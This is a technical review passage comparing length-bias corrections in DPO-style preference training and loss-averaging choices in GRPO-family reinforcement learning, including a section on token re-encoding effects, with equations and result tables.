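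## Length penalties, token sampling and other corrections

Several methods keep a summed score but correct for length without dividing by it. R-DPO leaves the sum unchanged and adds a length term to the loss. SamPO, LD-DPO, POET and D2PO change which tokens enter the sum or how much each one counts. The added term can offset a preference for length already in the labels, while changing the sum affects only the scoring.

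### R-DPO charges for each token

Park and colleagues start from the same goal as DPO but charge the policy a fixed price, alpha, for every token it writes. The reward $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, and the rest of the DPO derivation goes through as before. The best policy is DPO's $\pi^*$ with an extra factor for length, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*_{\alpha}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y \mid x)\; e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$$

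With $s(y)$ for this policy's implicit reward and $C(x)$ for a term that depends only on the prompt, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = s(y) + \alpha|y| + C(x)$$

As in DPO, the prompt's term cancels within a pair, but the lengths cancel only if they are equal. With $m$ for the ordinary DPO margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The plus sign is correct, even though it raises the total when the chosen response is longer. The added term contains no model parameters, so training can't increase it. It accounts for part of the judgment in advance and leaves less for the policy to fit. For example, with an alpha of 0.01, a length difference of 100 tokens and a DPO margin of zero, the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the chosen response is longer, and rises to 0.73 if it is shorter.

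Choosing alpha therefore means assuming how strongly the judges favor longer responses. An alpha of 0.01 corresponds to judges who would pick the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time when the difference is 100 tokens. If the judges do have this bias, the term accounts for it. If they have no length bias, the longer response wins only half of these comparisons, and training can match that only by giving it an implicit reward 1 lower than the shorter one's, so R-DPO would add a preference for short responses that the judges didn't express.

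The ratio of alpha to beta determines how strongly the length penalty affects the policy. With alpha at 0.01 and beta at 0.1, each extra token multiplies a response's probability at the optimum by 0.905, and 100 extra tokens divide it by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but lowering beta without lowering alpha still strengthens the penalty's effect.

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare sampled answers with the datasets' preferred answers, using 256 prompts per test. At matched average length, the penalized models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and close to 15% on summaries. These comparisons changed beta as well as alpha, setting penalized runs with a small beta against runs with a beta of 0.5, and the penalized models had moved further from the reference model. The gain shows that a penalty lets a team loosen the constraint on that movement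 without getting longer answers. With beta held fixed, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

Over two epochs of training on dialogue, the penalized model kept improving after plain DPO's early peak. It finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, less than 40% of the KL divergence, and responses nearly half as long.

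Values of alpha don't transfer well between datasets. Park and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue, but for summaries they list 0.05 in one place and 0.2 and 0.5 in another. Summaries may tolerate a larger length penalty because their lengths vary much less, with a standard deviation of about 14 tokens compared with 74 for dialogue.

### SamPO counts equal numbers of tokens

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, counts every token of the shorter response and an equally large random sample from the longer one. For responses of 200 and 100 tokens, it draws 100 of the 200 and adds up their log-ratios. Averaged over the random draws, the margin is

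$$\mathbb{E}[m] = \beta\,\min(n_w,n_l)\,(\bar a_w-\bar a_l)$$

where $n$ is a response's token count and $\bar a$ its average log-ratio. On average, then, SamPO is length-normalized DPO with beta multiplied by the length of the shorter response. It avoids the tiny margins that a fixed beta of 0.1 gives with averages, and it doesn't give very short responses the outsized token weights that a large fixed beta does. The price is noise, since a decisive token in the longer response may miss the draw.

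Lu and colleagues also tried a version without the noise, which multiplies the difference in averages by the mean of the two lengths. This product is the first term of the earlier formula, which split the margin into a per-token advantage and a length part. On Tulu2-13B-SFT, this version produced shorter answers than SamPO (283 tokens against 339) but had a lower length-controlled win rate (14.53% against 17.60%). They attribute the difference to variation among tokens that averaging removes.

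The table compares SamPO with plain DPO in their tests. The first two rows give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last two give win rates against the starting model.

| Model and task | DPO win rate | SamPO win rate | DPO tokens | SamPO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B-SFT | 15.02% | 17.60% | 372 | 339 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 23.20% | 32.01% | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 74.49% | 82.80% | 250 | 113 |
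| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 60.98% | 65.71% | 54 | 70 |

SamPO won more often in all four rows, but its summaries were longer than DPO's, so it didn't always shorten answers, even in its developers' own tests.

SamPO's most telling result came from training on pairs whose chosen response was shorter, where it raised the average score from plain DPO's 40.59 to 49.73. Most of that gain came from IFEval, where SamPO scored 33.93 and plain DPO scored 6.00. Accuracy on grade-school maths also rose, from 34.50 to 41.70. SamPO's IFEval score was still below the starting model's 37.17, so it prevented a collapse but did not make this half of the data useful for teaching the model to follow instructions.

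Lu and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 preference pairs and had people mark its answers as acceptable or not. On average, they accepted 78.23% of answers with SamPO and 72.00% with DPO. The gap was widest in logical reasoning, at 83.57% against 73.25%.

### Discounting or cutting the end

Liu and colleagues' argument about raw probabilities fails, as an earlier section explained, but their correction, LD-DPO, can be judged on its results. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response and discounts the rest of the longer one. Their paper calls the discount alpha. To keep it apart from R-DPO's penalty, call it $c$. If the same discount applies to the reference model, as it must for margins to start at zero, a response's score is

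$$\beta\left[\sum_{t \le k} a_t + c\sum_{t>k} a_t\right], \qquad k=\min(n_w,n_l)$$

Setting $c$ to 1 gives plain DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores everything past the shorter response's length. The best values were 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and 0.1 to 0.2 lower for models that started from base versions. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.5 made answers much shorter. Lowering it further changed their length little and reduced quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that the text past the shorter response's length contains preferences worth learning.

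They compared three of the corrections on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the average number of tokens.

| Method | Llama2-13B-Chat | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.46%, 452 | 38.28%, 326 | 34.09%, 373 |
| DPO | 25.52%, 487 | 40.21%, 393 | 35.63%, 437 |
| R-DPO | 26.27%, 461 | 41.07%, 318 | 38.85%, 365 |
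| SamPO | 26.09%, 484 | 40.77%, 368 | 37.05%, 399 |
| LD-DPO | 28.20%, 449 | 44.00%, 308 | 40.88%, 356 |

LD-DPO performs best throughout, but it had a tuning advantage because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $c$ and chose among them by benchmark performance, while R-DPO ran at a single alpha of 0.05. The length figures are more informative. R-DPO and LD-DPO brought answers back to roughly their starting length, while SamPO removed only part of the length that DPO had added.

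POET cuts both responses to the shorter one's length. Its score is the same as LD-DPO's with $c$ at 0, and it has nothing to tune. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* justifies the cut by measuring how early quality differences appear. Both responses in each of 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs were cut at various points, a model completed them, and a reward model scored the completions. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses opened early and grew more slowly as more of the text was kept.

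A second test measured how often the original label still held after cutting. It held in 91.4% of cases when the responses came from other models, and in 93.8% and 98.5% on two sets of the trained model's own responses. So up to 8.6% of the labels may be wrong after cutting. The test used general chat prompts, and the share could be much higher for proofs or programs that go wrong near the end.

POET shortened answers by 11% to 19% across four models when combined with DPO. Its effect on quality was less clear. On Llama-3-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Adding POET to SimPO, however, made the two base models' answers about 10% longer.

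D2PO, from *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, applies its discount by position and ignores the other response's length. It multiplies the log-ratio at position $t$, counted from zero, by $\gamma^t$. The best value of gamma was 0.98, which halves a token's weight about every 34 tokens. A response of $n$ tokens then carries a total weight of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

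This total is 43.4 for 100 tokens and 49.1 for 200, and it can never exceed 50. Length has little effect because tokens after the first couple of hundred have almost no weight. The paper defends this weighting by showing that DPO changes a model's predictions most at early positions, and that the model is already confident about later tokens. That argument is reasonable for tone, format and the choice of approach, but weaker for a long calculation, where a wrong digit at token 500 would have a weight of about 0.00004.

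With pairs sampled from the models themselves, D2PO achieved higher length-controlled win rates than DPO, with 53.5% against 47.6% for Llama3-8B, 59.7% against 53.4% for Gemma2-9B and 62.1% against 53.3% for Mistral-NeMo-12B. Human evaluators compared 200 Gemma2 answers from each of two benchmarks. They preferred D2PO's answers to DPO's by 116 to 48 on one benchmark and by 107 to 31 on the other. D2PO performed worse than DPO on both benchmarks when gamma was above 1, which favours late tokens.

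In all these comparisons, some of the improvement over DPO may come from a looser constraint to the reference model and have nothing to do with length. SamPO, LD-DPO, POET and D2PO shrink the sum over tokens, and the smaller margins keep the pairs' weights high for longer, much as a lower beta would. The tests by Liu and colleagues and in the D2PO paper left beta at 0.1 for every method that uses a reference model. A plain DPO run at a lower beta would settle the question.

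### An independent comparison

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, September 2026) proposes its own correction and tests R-DPO and SamPO on labels that clearly favour longer responses. The labels come from MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people from a pool of 227. Dropping ties left 30,847 judgments. In 58.7% of these, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of the time.

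They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct but used LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. All methods started from the same model at each size, and each ran with three random seeds, a beta of 0.1 and 1,000 updates on 32 judgments each. Each trained model then answered 300 held-out prompts, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer.

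BA-DPO adds a learned term to the DPO margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m+\theta\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a response at least 1.5 times as long as its partner and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the judges' bias towards such responses. The structure is the same as R-DPO's, except that a yes-or-no feature replaces the token difference and the coefficient is estimated during training. One version gives all judges the same $\theta$. Another adds a deviation for each judge, but this barely changes the trained policy, which does not receive the judge's identity as input.

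Ferrara and colleagues ran a check with a known bias by planting a preference for certain names in the signatures of responses. DPO raised the favoured names' probability from about 0.5 to between 0.96 and 0.99, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

The table gives the length results for the version with a single theta. "Removed" is the share of DPO's length increase that a method eliminated. The gap is how much more accurately the implicit reward predicts held-out judgments when the responses differ clearly in length than when they don't. A positive gap suggests that the implicit reward reflects the judges' preference for length.

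| Method | 0.5B tokens | Removed | Gap | 8B tokens | Removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | | | 310 | | |
| DPO | 385 | | 0.126 | 378 | | 0.095 |
| R-DPO, alpha 0.005 | 311 | 77% | −0.040 | 317 | 89% | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 | 383 | −7% | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 45% | 0.019 | 344 | 50% | 0.034 |

R-DPO removed most of the added length, but its gap turned negative. In one run of the smaller model, R-DPO's implicit reward matched the judges' choice on only 47% of the pairs with clearly unequal lengths. The judges mostly chose the longer response in those pairs, so accuracy below half means that the implicit reward tended to favour the shorter one. Ferrara and colleagues describe this as inverting the bias. This is true of the implicit reward on stored responses, but R-DPO's own answers were still slightly longer than the starting model's.

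R-DPO collapsed with an alpha of 0.02, a previously published setting. Answers from the smaller model fell to 138 tokens, less than half the starting length, and a reward model rated them below the untrained model's. For responses 200 tokens apart, using an alpha of 0.02 amounts to assuming that judges would choose the longer of two equally good ones 98% of the time, compared with 73% for an alpha of 0.005. Liu and colleagues ran R-DPO at 0.05 with the same beta and saw no collapse, which is puzzling. Their data differed, and their code may have measured length differently.

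BA-DPO removed about half of the increase at both model sizes, and did so again when Ferrara and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B. Its gap was close to zero, so it did better than R-DPO on this measure. But the measure favours BA-DPO somewhat, because it uses the same definition of "long" that BA-DPO trains on. Quality scores can't show which method is better, because at 8B the reward model ranked the methods in order of answer length.

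### Why SamPO made these answers longer

SamPO's answers were clearly longer than DPO's at 0.5B. At 8B, the difference of about five tokens was within the noise, and the 95% interval for the removed share was −7% plus or minus 9 points. Lu and colleagues had reported shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, as had Liu and colleagues for all six of their models. The discrepancy with these earlier reports probably comes from the labels.

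SamPO corrects how responses are scored but doesn't change the preference labels, so any preference for length in the labels remains. In UltraFeedback, the longer response won at most about 56% of the time, since Lu and colleagues could draw 27,000 pairs with a shorter chosen response from its 61,000 pairs. MultiPref's judges favored longer responses much more strongly. In the earlier example of a 200-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, plain DPO's first update lowered the end token's logit by 0.025. SamPO lowers it by the same amount on average, because it always counts the shorter response's end token but counts the longer one's only half the time. On data where longer responses usually win, these reductions add up and the model learns to stop later.

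SamPO's smaller margins then let the policy move further in that direction. At 0.5B, KL divergence per token was 0.044 for SamPO and 0.033 for DPO. At 8B, it was 0.022 for SamPO and 0.018 for DPO. These figures are consistent with a looser constraint, but nobody has tested the explanation by training SamPO on both datasets under identical conditions.

The results also conflict less than they appear to. Lu and colleagues had already found that SamPO produced longer summaries than DPO. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SamPO's MT-Bench answers were longer than DPO's for two of the six models (390 tokens against 368, and 343 against 321).

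### One pair under each correction

In an invented pair, every token of the chosen response has a log-ratio of −0.01, every token of the rejected one has a log-ratio of −0.03, and beta is 0.1. The table gives the margin when the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, and when those lengths are swapped. For R-DPO and BA-DPO, the margin includes the added term. The "late error" column assumes that the rejected response is the longer one and has a mistake at its 180th token. It gives the amount added to the margin when training cuts that token's probability to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

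| Method | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter | Late error | Setting to tune | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.23 | Beta | Length scales the margin |
| R-DPO, alpha 0.01 | 1.10 | −0.50 | 0.23 | Price per token | Answers become too short |
| BA-DPO, theta 0.8 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.23 | Definition of "long" | Treats useful length as bias |
| SamPO | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 or 0.23 | None beyond beta | Keeps the labels' length preference |
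| LD-DPO, $c$ 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.12 | Discount on the excess | Learns less from late content |
| POET | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | None beyond beta | Label may not fit the cut pair |
| D2PO, gamma 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.006 | Rate of decay | Ignores late errors |

SamPO and POET give identical margins in both arrangements only because every token in a response has the same log-ratio. In the late-error example, R-DPO and BA-DPO keep every token, SamPO drops the error in about half of its draws, LD-DPO halves the error's contribution, and POET always drops it. D2PO keeps less than 3% of the error's contribution, and would also do this to a late error in the shorter response if both responses were long.

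The large positive and negative totals for R-DPO and BA-DPO come mostly from the added term, so they don't show that the policy has learned anything. A training log should record the plain DPO margin separately, because a rise in preference accuracy may otherwise reflect only how many chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones.

### When a longer answer deserves to win

A longer response often wins because it contains something the judge needed, such as a key step in a proof, error handling in a program, or the third of three items the user asked for. Suppose such a response is 100 tokens longer and has a true reward lead of 0.8, so a judge picks it 69% of the time. R-DPO with an alpha of 0.01 subtracts 1 from the lead, so the policy learns to favour the incomplete answer by 0.2.

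Preference labels alone can't show whether a preference for longer responses was deserved, as Ferrara and colleagues prove for their model. Adding a constant to the reward of every long response, and subtracting the same constant from every judge's bias, leaves all predicted votes unchanged. BA-DPO therefore can't determine how much extra length is worth. In their experiments, theta started at zero and had a much higher learning rate than the policy, so it absorbed most of the shared preference for length before the policy could. That keeps answers near the starting model's length, which is sensible only if that length was about right.

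Removing all of DPO's length increase is therefore the wrong target. A team needs outside evidence about its judges, which the padding test described earlier can provide. Suppose the judges prefer a version with 100 tokens of filler 62% of the time. Dividing the log-odds of 0.49 by 100 tokens suggests an alpha of about 0.005. This estimate includes only the preference for length that adds nothing, whereas an estimate from ordinary pairs also includes wins that longer answers deserved. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a similar approach for BA-DPO, using a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased.

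The length penalty can also vary by task. The R-DPO derivation works for any penalty that depends on the prompt and the response, so alpha can be 0.005 for casual questions and zero for proofs, code and requests for detail. This avoids penalizing length in the tasks most likely to need the extra tokens. If the padding test finds no preference for filler but answers still get longer, the labels are a less likely cause. SamPO is then better to try first because it doesn't add a preference for short answers. LD-DPO is worth the tuning effort when content late in the response matters somewhat. POET and D2PO suit general chat better than long reasoning, where the token that decides the comparison may come last.

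## Training on sampled responses: loss averaging and re-encoding

DPO and its variants usually train on pairs collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. Two choices can add preferences that the scores don't contain: how the program averages the loss over tokens, and whether it trains on the exact tokens the policy sampled.

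### Comparing each response with its group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It doesn't need the second network that the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains to predict rewards. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the rewards can come from a reward model or from a checker, such as a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution.

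For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. In a group with two of each, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are 1 and −1. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

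Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Leaving out a penalty for moving away from the reference model, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}, \qquad \ell_{i,t}=\min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved more than $\epsilon$ (often 0.2) from 1 in the direction the advantage favours.

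### What dividing by length does

At the first update every ratio is 1, so each token's weight in the gradient is $A_i/|y_i|$, apart from the common factor $1/G$. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token failure and −0.001 in a 1,000-token failure, so the long failure gets a tenth of the penalty per token. Among successes, each token of a short answer gets more credit than each token of a long one.

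Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, conclude that GRPO favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. The end token shows when this changes output length. With $\bar p$ again standing for the end token's average probability, a response of $n$ tokens pushes the end token's logit by

$$A\left(\frac{1}{n}-\bar p\right)$$

If $\bar p$ is 1/550, which fits a policy whose answers average 550 tokens, a failed answer of 100 tokens contributes −0.0082 to the push toward stopping, and one of 1,000 tokens contributes +0.0008. Together they make stopping less likely. If the loss were not divided by answer length, the contributions would be −0.82 and +0.82 and would cancel.

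Two successes of the same lengths would have an equal and opposite effect. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the length effect cancels at this step if successes and failures have the same mix of lengths. Dividing by length therefore doesn't automatically make every answer longer. But if the text shows signs that an answer is going wrong, the model can learn to keep writing in those contexts and to stop early elsewhere. This explanation follows from the loss, and it fits reports that wrong answers lengthen the most.

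The effect can also favor shorter outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to find the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, and the extra credit given to each of their tokens pushed the model to list fewer objects.

### Dr. GRPO's constant divisor

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, instead of by each response's length. With a constant of 1,000, each token in either failed response gets −0.001. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

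The Dr. GRPO experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths questions and rewarded only a correct final answer. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had mostly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length divisor.

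You can't tell from a method's name which divisor a program uses, so judging a run requires reading the line of code that averages the loss. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes GRPO itself with a single ratio for the whole response and no division by length.

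*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier. With a constant divisor, a very long response contributes many terms, so it can dominate an update.

### DAPO's average over all tokens

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sums the token terms across the whole group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Every token then has equal weight, so longer responses have more weight in total. The paper argues that GRPO's averaging penalizes very long samples full of gibberish or repetition too weakly, and that the model learns too little from good long solutions.

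The table compares the rules on two successful responses of 200 tokens each and two failed ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. All figures are multiplied by the group size, four, to match the example above.

| Rule | Each token, successes | Each token, short failure | Each token, long failure | Total, successes | Total, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.005 | −0.01 | −0.001 | 2 | −2 |
| Dr. GRPO, constant 1,000 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
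| DAPO | 0.0027 | −0.0027 | −0.0027 | 1.07 | −2.93 |
| Balanced Aggregation | 0.005 | −0.0018 | −0.0018 | 2 | −2 |

The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 maths problems with integer answers and added its changes one at a time. Averaging the loss over tokens raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 41% to 42%, and the team credits it mainly with steadier training and healthier growth in response length. Changing the treatment of over-long responses raised accuracy more. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss raised it from 30% to 36%, since a sound solution no longer counted as a failure just for reaching the length limit. A penalty for approaching the limit later raised it from 38% to 41%. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the changes.

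### GSPO's length-normalized ratio

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) changes the probability ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, and take its $|y_i|$-th root:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the response. The root, or normalized ratio, is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.0002. The ratio for the whole response is then 1.02 if the response has 100 tokens and 1.22 if it has 1,000, so clipping at 1.2 would affect only the longer response. The normalized ratio is 1.0002 for both. Zheng and colleagues clip the normalized ratio to the range 0.9997 to 1.0004.

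*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the full ratio correctly reweights responses sampled from an older version of the policy, but varies greatly for long responses. Taking the root reduces this variation but makes the correction inexact.

GSPO's normalized ratio doesn't remove GRPO's length effect. Differentiating $s_iA_i$ gives each token the weight $s_iA_i/|y_i|$, which equals GRPO's at the first update. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect matters more in GSPO because GSPO clips whole responses and excludes far more tokens from the update, while in GRPO the contributions of successes and failures roughly balance.

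Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO trains more efficiently and gets better benchmark results than GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Qwen team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and *Glasseek* (2026) builds on GSPO to train search agents. The gains may not come from the ratio itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both runs, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

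### Comparisons from 2026

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It keeps the rest of DAPO fixed and compares GRPO's average over responses, DAPO's average over tokens, and a new rule that averages over tokens separately for successes and failures. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six maths and coding benchmarks at the end of training.

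| Model and training set | Per response | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.46 | 33.64 | 34.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.81 | 43.60 | 46.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.72 | 32.92 | 33.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.14 | 43.49 | 46.40 |

GRPO's averaging rule beat DAPO's in three of the four rows, but at each run's best checkpoint, DAPO's rule won in three of four. The differences are small and inconsistent, so neither rule is a safe default. Huang and colleagues find that averaging over tokens does better when response lengths vary widely, and that averaging over responses does better when successes and failures differ a lot in average length.

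They call the second problem a bias because DAPO's average gives the longer side more total weight, as the earlier table shows. The exact gradient of the expected reward is also a sum over tokens, so it has the same imbalance, but there the imbalance makes individual updates noisy without shifting their average. When each response gets only a final reward, no weighting by length can both keep the gradient unbiased and treat all lengths alike. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) cites a proof of this by Ding and colleagues.

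Other measurements provide weaker evidence for the link between GRPO and long wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote longer wrong answers than right ones when trained with GRPO's loss averaging. Hard questions could cause part of that gap, since they tend to lead to both longer answers and more errors. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 grade-school maths problems. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong responses together produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone, which suggests that the wrong responses cause the growth.

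### Checkable answers and human preferences

The averaging experiments above all used tasks with checkable results, mostly maths and code. None used rewards learned from human preferences, so their accuracy gains may not carry over to chat models.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained chat models with GRPO and a learned reward. Qwen3-8B's average answer on an Arena-Hard benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, which the paper attributes to a preference for length in the reward. Its method rescales each reward according to the response's length relative to the group. With this method, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. That suggests most of the growth came from the reward, though the experiment doesn't test different ways of averaging the loss.

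The divisor works the same way for either kind of reward, but a reward model changes which responses fall below average. If it gives longer responses higher rewards, short responses tend to have negative advantages. Training then pushes the model to stop later, both by reinforcing long responses with positive advantages and by discouraging short ones with negative advantages, whatever the divisor. Dr. GRPO can't correct this, because the length preference is already in the advantages.

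A team training on human preferences should therefore measure the reward model's length preference first, then compare divisors with the rewards held fixed. Logging length separately for responses above and below their group's average reward shows whether the growth is mainly in the low-scoring ones. If it is, a constant divisor is a reasonable first thing to try, but the learning rate should be retuned because the constant changes the size of the gradient.

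### One text, several token sequences

Whatever the divisor, the update relies on the program scoring the same tokens the policy sampled. But the policy can split a text into tokens in a non-standard way that the tokenizer would never produce. In Dong and Qin's example from Qwen2.5, "The" is a single token, but the policy can also write it as "T" followed by "he".

Suppose the policy gives the token "The" a probability of 0.30 (log-probability −1.20). It gives "T" a probability of 0.02 and "he" after "T" a probability of 0.5, so the pair has a probability of 0.01 (log-probability −4.61). Both sequences produce the same text. If the policy samples the pair and the sampling program passes only text to the trainer, the trainer encodes it as "The" and scores a token the policy didn't sample. The reward is still correct because the text hasn't changed. But if the response failed, training lowers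 the probability of "The" and affects the sampled pair only indirectly, through parameters the two sequences share.

The same can happen in DPO when a team samples responses from its own model and stores them as text. (Errors at the prompt boundary, covered with the mask, can affect stored pairs from any source.)

### How far a changed encoding moves an update

Dong and Qin measured the effect on single updates. They sampled answers to three-digit addition problems from Qwen2.5-0.5B and computed one update from a batch of eight responses. They then returned to the same checkpoint, split some tokens in two without changing the text, and computed the update again with the same rewards. For two updates $u$ and $v$, each a change in the trained parameters, they measured

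$$c = \frac{\lVert u-v\rVert}{\tfrac12(\lVert u\rVert+\lVert v\rVert)}$$

For comparison, they computed $c$ between the original update and one from a different batch. They reported the ratio $R$, which is the average $c$ for splitting divided by the average $c$ for changing the batch.

Splitting one randomly chosen token per response, about one token in 25, moved the update a little over half as far as changing the whole batch did (a ratio of 0.556). That is a large shift, because updates from different batches pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine of 0.308. The ratio was 0.715 for splitting the earliest possible token and 0.433 for the latest, but early and late tokens also differ in content, so position may not be the only cause.

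The ratio rose with the share of tokens split in all four models.

| Model | About 3% split | About 10% split | About a third split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

These runs trained small LoRA matrices. Training all of Qwen2.5-0.5B's parameters lowered the ratio from 0.764 to 0.511, averaged over six split rates. Using the raw gradient instead of the optimizer's step gave 0.426 for one random token, so the optimizer enlarges the effect but doesn't create it. Dong and Qin also tried five objectives, including GRPO's average and a GSPO-style ratio, and the shift remained substantial with all of them.

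The shifts also had a direction in common. Their alignment across batches, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones, was 0.037 for one random split and 0.160 for the earliest split, compared with 0.011 for changes of batch. Shifts that share a direction can add up instead of canceling out. Dong and Qin didn't test whether the direction persists from one checkpoint to the next, so they can't say how much the shifts would build up over a training run.

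They also prove, for a simplified model, that no reweighting of tokens can remove the difference. In an example with four strings, aa, ab, ba and bb, a training step raises the probability of ab. If the tokenizer makes each string a single token, the step also lowers the logits of the other strings in proportion to their probabilities. When ba has probability 0.3 and bb has 0.1, a step of size 1 reduces their ratio from 3 to about 2.46. If the tokenizer instead uses one token per letter, the step doesn't change the probabilities that follow an initial b, so the ratio stays at 3. Dividing by length or applying a sequence ratio changes the size of the steps, but unless ba and bb are equally likely, the two tokenizers agree only when the step is zero. The proof assumes a separate table of probabilities for each tokenizer, while a neural network shares its parameters between them.

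### How often re-encoding changes tokens

The experiments split tokens far more often than a real pipeline changes them. To measure the real rate, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses from each of the four models in each of three settings, decoded them to text and encoded them again. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the grade-school maths set GSM8K, 4.1% of responses changed without a chat template and 5.2% with one. In every other case, at most 0.39% of responses changed.

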